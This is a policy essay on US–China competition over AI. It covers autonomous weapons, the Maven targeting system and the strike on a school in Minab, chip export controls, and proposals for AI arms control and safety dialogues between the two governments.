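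Michael Horowitz, who worked on both the retaliation and automated-threat experiments, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that AI could raise the risk of nuclear escalation, or that the dangers could make leaders more careful about where they use it. Both may be true at different stages in the life of a technology. He concedes that there is little evidence so far about how militaries will bring AI into their nuclear systems.

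### Must the strongest military give up control?

In their podcast, Chivvis and Kahl disagreed about weapons that choose or follow targets without a person guiding them. Kahl said everybody would prefer to keep people in control, but war was pushing toward weapons that operate without them. In Ukraine, pilots steer drones by video, and if the enemy jams the signal, computer vision on the drone can guide it the rest of the way.

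Chivvis saw a risk of "getting carried away by how impressive the technology is". He believed most people would want a human to make any decision to kill or go to war, however smart the AI was. Since the United States has the most advanced military in the world, he asked, "don't we kind of set the terms of this?"

Kahl replied that people should always make the decision to use force, and should answer for it. A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, which his office drafted, requires meaningful human oversight and judgment. But he did not think a person must steer a weapon all the way to its target, which jamming can make impossible. If people highly trust a system to behave as they intend, legally and morally, he said, "then it's just a weapon". He gave the example of the HARM, an American missile that homes in on radar. A pilot can lock it onto an enemy radar and fire. In another mode,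 the pilot fires before any radar is on, the missile loiters, and a decoy tempts the enemy into switching one on. Nobody chose that particular radar, but Kahl is comfortable with the weapon because he trusts its sensor.

Chivvis objected that an existing practice isn't necessarily a good one, and Kahl agreed. Chivvis also said that one would have to trust that the missile "isn't going to hit a village". He then called the issue complicated and changed the subject.

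Kahl's example is better than it first seems because it shows that people can exercise judgment before they fire. But it may not apply to the drones he was defending. A missile can identify a radar by its signal, which very few other things resemble. Telling a military truck from a civilian one by its shape is harder, so a drone that has to do this would need much more testing before people could trust it as much as the missile.

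He also left Chivvis's question about power mostly unanswered. The United States can decide what it builds, but it can't stop an enemy from jamming. Public opinion may give Washington less room for restraint than Chivvis hoped. Axios's *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults in which support for building AI-enabled weapons rose to 53 percent if another country was building them.

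The disagreement matters for Taiwan. Kahl said that plans to deter or defeat a Chinese invasion increasingly rely on thousands or tens of thousands of cheap drones with some autonomy. He pointed to Ukraine, where drones and AI tools have made it very hard for either army to take territory, and hoped that such weapons would discourage China from invading. They might, but if both navies had filled the strait with them, a crisis would also bring far more chances for the kind of misfire that Chivvis and Kavanagh fear. Kahl said he could argue that AI makes a miscalculation over Taiwan either more or less likely.

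### Maven and the school in Minab

Kahl and Chivvis mostly discussed how a weapon reaches its target. People can also lose control earlier, when they choose the targets. Kahl described Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence from many sources into one view of the battlefield for commanders. He expected such tools to recommend targets and the weapons to use against them. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Schneider reports that Horowitz told the ChinaTalk podcast that generals who trust their dashboards too much are a bigger risk than killer drones.

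The war with Iran, which began three months after Kahl and Chivvis spoke, tested this. Maven reportedly helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average, although many teams could have worked on them at once. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. According to press reports citing US officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

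Palantir denies that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by the company Anthropic, at the time.

By November 26 the Pentagon had not released its findings, so it is unclear whether Maven recommended the school as a target, whether Claude played any part, who checked the intelligence, or what the warnings contained. Officials working from old information could have made the same mistake without AI, as they did in Belgrade.

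If the reports about outdated intelligence are right, the weapon may have worked as its designers intended. It would then have passed Kahl's test of trust in the weapon but failed Chivvis's test about the village. A person's approval would have made little difference unless that person had the time and a reason to ask how old the intelligence was. In the podcast, Kahl said it was "especially reckless" to adopt AI quickly without ethical and legal safeguards, and Chivvis added that the government was firing many of the people who understood these problems. Kahl said they included military lawyers and inspectors general.

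## What does he make of the AI race with China, and what should the two countries negotiate?

Chivvis wants the United States to compete with China over AI without treating every Chinese gain as an emergency. He thinks the American lead leaves time to be careful with the technology and to negotiate. This view fits the relationship he hopes the two countries will have by the mid-2030s, in which AI plays only a small part.

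### A bargain for the 2030s

Chivvis described that relationship in his chapter of the 2024 volume he wrote with colleagues. He expects neither economy to outgrow the other by much. Most economists, he writes, predict that China will grow by 2 to 5 percent a year over two decades, which might make its economy about 15 percent larger than America's by 2050. He thinks that lead would be too small for China to make a realistic attempt to dominate the world. He also expects a rough military balance in East Asia, as the United States adds bombers and submarines, its allies grow stronger and Taiwan improves its defenses.

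Under Chivvis's bargain, the United States would accept China's growth but still keep it from dominating Asia. China would settle for something close to equality in East Asia and a larger role elsewhere, without trying to replace the United States as the leading power. It would keep its claim to Taiwan but not step up efforts to take it by force. Military crisis procedures, arms control and work on shared problems would support the bargain as what Chivvis calls "scaffolding". He would include AI norms in this scaffolding, and would value an agreement on them partly because it could help steady the relationship.

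He admits that the plan has a large gap. The United States and China disagree about what the status quo in Taiwan is, and no set of AI rules would settle that. By the late 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union basically agreed on what the status quo in Europe was.

### Export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Chivvis doesn't object in principle, because countries have always guarded important technologies, sometimes from allies. But he thinks the controls can "only delay" China, whose own researchers will eventually catch up. Each new restriction therefore adds less security than the last, and he expected Washington to add them more slowly over the following decade, which would remove one source of friction.

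Two years later Washington was still adding export controls. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries' data centers, and a rule to restrict this took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips provide. Because US officials fear that buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand pass chips on to China, suppliers also need licenses to send chips there unless the customer is American.

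Washington has also loosened some controls. In January 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would deny license applications for H200-class chips and began reviewing them case by case. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), presented the November rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. So the rule doesn't refute a forecast that runs to the mid-2030s, but it suggests how the forecast could fail, because American officials have a reason to write a new control whenever Chinese companies find a way around an old one.

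Chivvis also warned that Beijing would retaliate if the restrictions spread. In October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, and technology already public would be exempt. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology behind models trained on sensitive national data and behind AI agents that serve national defense.

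China's commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, so they may not be retaliation. They also fit Chivvis's hope that both governments would come to see such limits as normal. Beijing will find it harder to call American controls illegitimate now that it is writing its own.

A delay may also be worth more than Chivvis allowed, because a year or two is a long time in a field that moves this fast. American chip controls have helped to keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, AsiaOne reports, although Chinese rivals are finding ways to narrow the gap. But Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times predict that more curbs will push Chinese firms to become self-sufficient. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering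 few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind. The controls could therefore reduce Washington's later influence even if they hold China back now.

### A race without a finish line

When Chivvis and Kahl discussed the AI race with China in November 2025, Chivvis asked what competing over AI meant in practice. He proposed three dimensions: innovation, or staying ahead on the latest technology; integration, or using AI at home to make the economy more productive; and AI diffusion, his term for the spread of one country's AI systems to others. Kahl added government adoption of AI, above all by national security agencies, and a race to the bottom on safety, which he thought both countries should avoid.

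Kahl saw a clear American lead only in innovation. He put the best Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones. He also said about 75 percent of the world's high-end computing power for AI was in the United States or under American control, compared with 15 percent for China. But China installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024, while the United States installed about 35,000, and he expected China to be better at using AI to increase factory output. China could also win over poorer countries, where American companies see too few paying customers, by subsidizing data centers along with the roads and power they need.

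Chivvis was most skeptical about diffusion, and asked why it should matter to the United States whose AI Nigeria uses. Kahl answered that it would bring influence and business, and that Chinese models censor. Kahl had asked his students to write memos on a crisis in the South China Sea, then asked an American model and a Chinese one how Beijing would respond to their recommendations, and got very different answers. Chivvis wondered whether American AI would also strengthen any authoritarian government that bought it, and Kahl conceded that it could.

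Chivvis's main point was that nobody will win this race. He said Americans are used to contests they expect to win outright, such as the Cold War and the war in Afghanistan, but "China's not going anywhere" and the technology's frontier keeps moving. If he is right, a country that falls six months behind can catch up, so there is less reason to take reckless risks to stay ahead.

### The case for caution

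Near the end of the podcast, Chivvis asked Kahl which danger should take priority, losing ground to China or uncontrolled AI. Losing ground would reduce American influence, wealth and perhaps military advantage. He called these losses important but mostly not catastrophic. Uncontrolled AI might be catastrophic if terrorists used it or if its goals conflicted with those of the people in charge. He suggested that since the United States was ahead, it could go slowly, or at least look for common ground with Beijing.

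Chivvis suspected that industry was exaggerating the danger of falling behind. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, had recently warned, in Chivvis's paraphrase, that the United States would lose the race unless it lifted its regulations on AI. Chivvis thought this sounded self-interested. He worried that threat inflation, or exaggerating a danger, would push the country into steps it would regret.

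Kahl had figures to support Chivvis's suspicion, though a self-interested warning can still be true. He said Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, would produce several hundred thousand of its best AI chips in 2025, each 60 to 70 percent as good as a chip Nvidia released in 2022. Nvidia would ship seven million chips that year, including millions far better than the 2022 model. Kahl also pointed out that the people who exaggerate China's progress accuse those who worry about AI catastrophes of threat inflation. Either side can make that accusation, so it is no substitute for examining the evidence for each danger.

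Kahl agreed that Washington should talk to Beijing but doubted that either country would slow down, since both see AI as essential to their prosperity and security. Chivvis replied that getting rivals to hold back is the purpose of arms control. Kahl answered that inspectors can count bombers on a runway, but can't easily check a technology that will be "laced into everything". Chivvis accepted that this was a real problem.

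Kahl's better objection was that a war over Taiwan would be catastrophic too, and that falling behind could help bring one about if drones and other military AI help to deter a Chinese invasion. Chivvis can't easily dismiss this, because he counts avoiding a war with China among America's most vital interests. But this argument for military AI gives companies no reason to rush out more powerful models for everyone else.

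The American lead is also a weaker basis for caution than Chivvis suggested. He said the United States was pretty far ahead in all the areas they had discussed, although Kahl had just described China's advantage in robots. The lead in models was only months, which leaves little room to slow down alone. The lead in chips was larger, and Kahl gave export controls much of the credit for it. Chivvis's case for caution therefore relies on the delay caused by export controls, which he had played down a year earlier.

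By late 2026 American companies still had the best models, with the Chinese some months behind. Chivvis's view of the technology has held up less well. In the podcast he called superintelligence, which Kahl had defined as AI smarter than the smartest humans, "very far in the future". AI systems now outdo human experts in parts of mathematics and at finding software flaws. Singer notes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that models such as Claude Mythos found security holes that experts had missed for decades. "Very far" is now hard to defend, even though AI systems are not better than people at everything.

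Faster progress makes the dangers of uncontrolled AI more urgent, which strengthens the case for caution. It could also undermine Chivvis's claim that falling behind would be tolerable. If the first country to build a superintelligence could use it to pull permanently ahead in research and weapons, the race would have a definite end, and losing it might be a catastrophe. Chivvis said most people would worry about superintelligence whether it was two years away or 200, but he did not discuss how a short timeline would affect the rest of his argument.

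### Rules for military AI

In 2024, Chivvis and Kavanagh called for a regime similar to arms control to govern how the United States and its adversaries, especially China, develop and deploy AI. This is the fullest proposal for an agreement, but it doesn't include any draft rules.

*Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives examples of what the rules might have to cover. An AI system could launch a cyberattack against the wrong target, or one country's autonomous ship could collide with another's. A rule might require the responsible government to report such an accident within hours.

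Chivvis and Kavanagh acknowledge the obstacles. The governments would have to agree on principles and then find a way to check compliance, while private companies lead AI development and the technology changes quickly. The regime would also have little effect without China. They advise American officials to go ahead with willing partners until China joins.

These obstacles are more serious for some rules than for others. A limit on the power of AI models would face all of them. A promise to report accidents would be much easier, because it would require no software inspections and armed forces know which weapons they have deployed, even when a company wrote the code.

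Chivvis thinks nuclear parity made Moscow more willing to negotiate. That suggests another difficulty with AI, because the United States is trying to stop China from catching up. Beijing may refuse serious limits until it has caught up, and may use any earlier talks to ask for chips.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

That is roughly what happened at the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Singer writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Kahl told Chivvis that Beijing tended to treat talks as a favor and ask for something in return, such as an American promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The Biden administration's one meaningful result was the November 2024 Biden–Xi statement on nuclear launches.

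Little happened on AI talks between the US and China in Trump's first year back in office. China raised AI as an area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but the two leaders did not discuss it in depth, according to CNAS. A month later, Kahl saw "zero appetite" for such talks in the administration. Trump and Xi met again in Beijing in May 2026, and their governments agreed to start a dialogue. In July they were planning the first session for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

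Xi's visit to Washington that September produced more. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The White House called the AI talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

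These arrangements are close to the scaffolding Chivvis described in 2024. An incident channel would be valuable if an automated patrol boat fired by mistake, provided the channel covered military accidents. It is unclear from the Chinese list whether it would.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the American rule on remote access took effect. Bessent announced afterward that they had agreed on human involvement in military AI, but AsiaOne quotes him describing the agreement both as requiring humans to be involved in any military decision that AI makes and as requiring a human to start any major military operation. The second version would let China's patrol boats fire on their own, since one shot is hardly a major operation, but one shot could start the kind of crisis that Chivvis and Kavanagh fear. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, according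 to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

The two presidents are still far apart on wider rules. In September, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

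### Safety in parallel, or no deal at all

Chivvis's Carnegie colleague Sheehan would ask for less. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now, and proposes "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer out of self-interest, whatever the other did. Their experts would meet to compare methods, such as ways to test whether a model can discover new pathogens or escape human control. Sheehan would probably share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable.

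American officials would not have to trust Chinese promises. Sheehan thinks that in a long technical discussion they could often tell whether the other side had thought seriously about a risk. He and Singer oppose trading chips for promises on safety. Sheehan argues that safety work is hard, and a government that did it only as a concession would do it badly.

This approach avoids the compliance problem, because neither government promises anything the other must verify. But Sheehan is mainly concerned with what powerful models could do, while Chivvis and Kavanagh are mainly concerned with armed forces misreading each other. Two countries with well-tested models could still go to war over a misfire. Preventing that would take military talks of the kind CNAS recommends.

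Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose any such agreement with China. Their paper, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank, argues that Americans would obey a treaty because the law would compel them to, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that China cheated. It also argues that China is behind in important areas and so would gain from anything that slowed the leader. Inspectors, it adds, would have nothing useful to count, because the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude largely wrote the part of the paper that makes this last point. They would rather deny China chips and chipmaking tools, and develop American AI as fast as possible.

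Their examples of failure are treaties that limited weapons, such as the Treaty of Versailles and the Cold War agreements with Moscow. These examples are a stronger argument against a limit on how capable AI may become, which Kahl also thought nearly impossible to verify, than against an incident channel. Beijing could lie over such a channel, but the United States would not give up any weapons or computing power by having one.

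Dodge and Hochberg also argue that computing power is poorly suited to caps, yet they want strict controls on chips and cloud access. The November rule caps computing power at data centers that serve Chinese companies. If American officials can measure computing power well enough to enforce that rule, they have part of what they would need to verify a treaty limit. Checking data centers inside China would be harder, because American officials could inspect them only if Beijing let them in.
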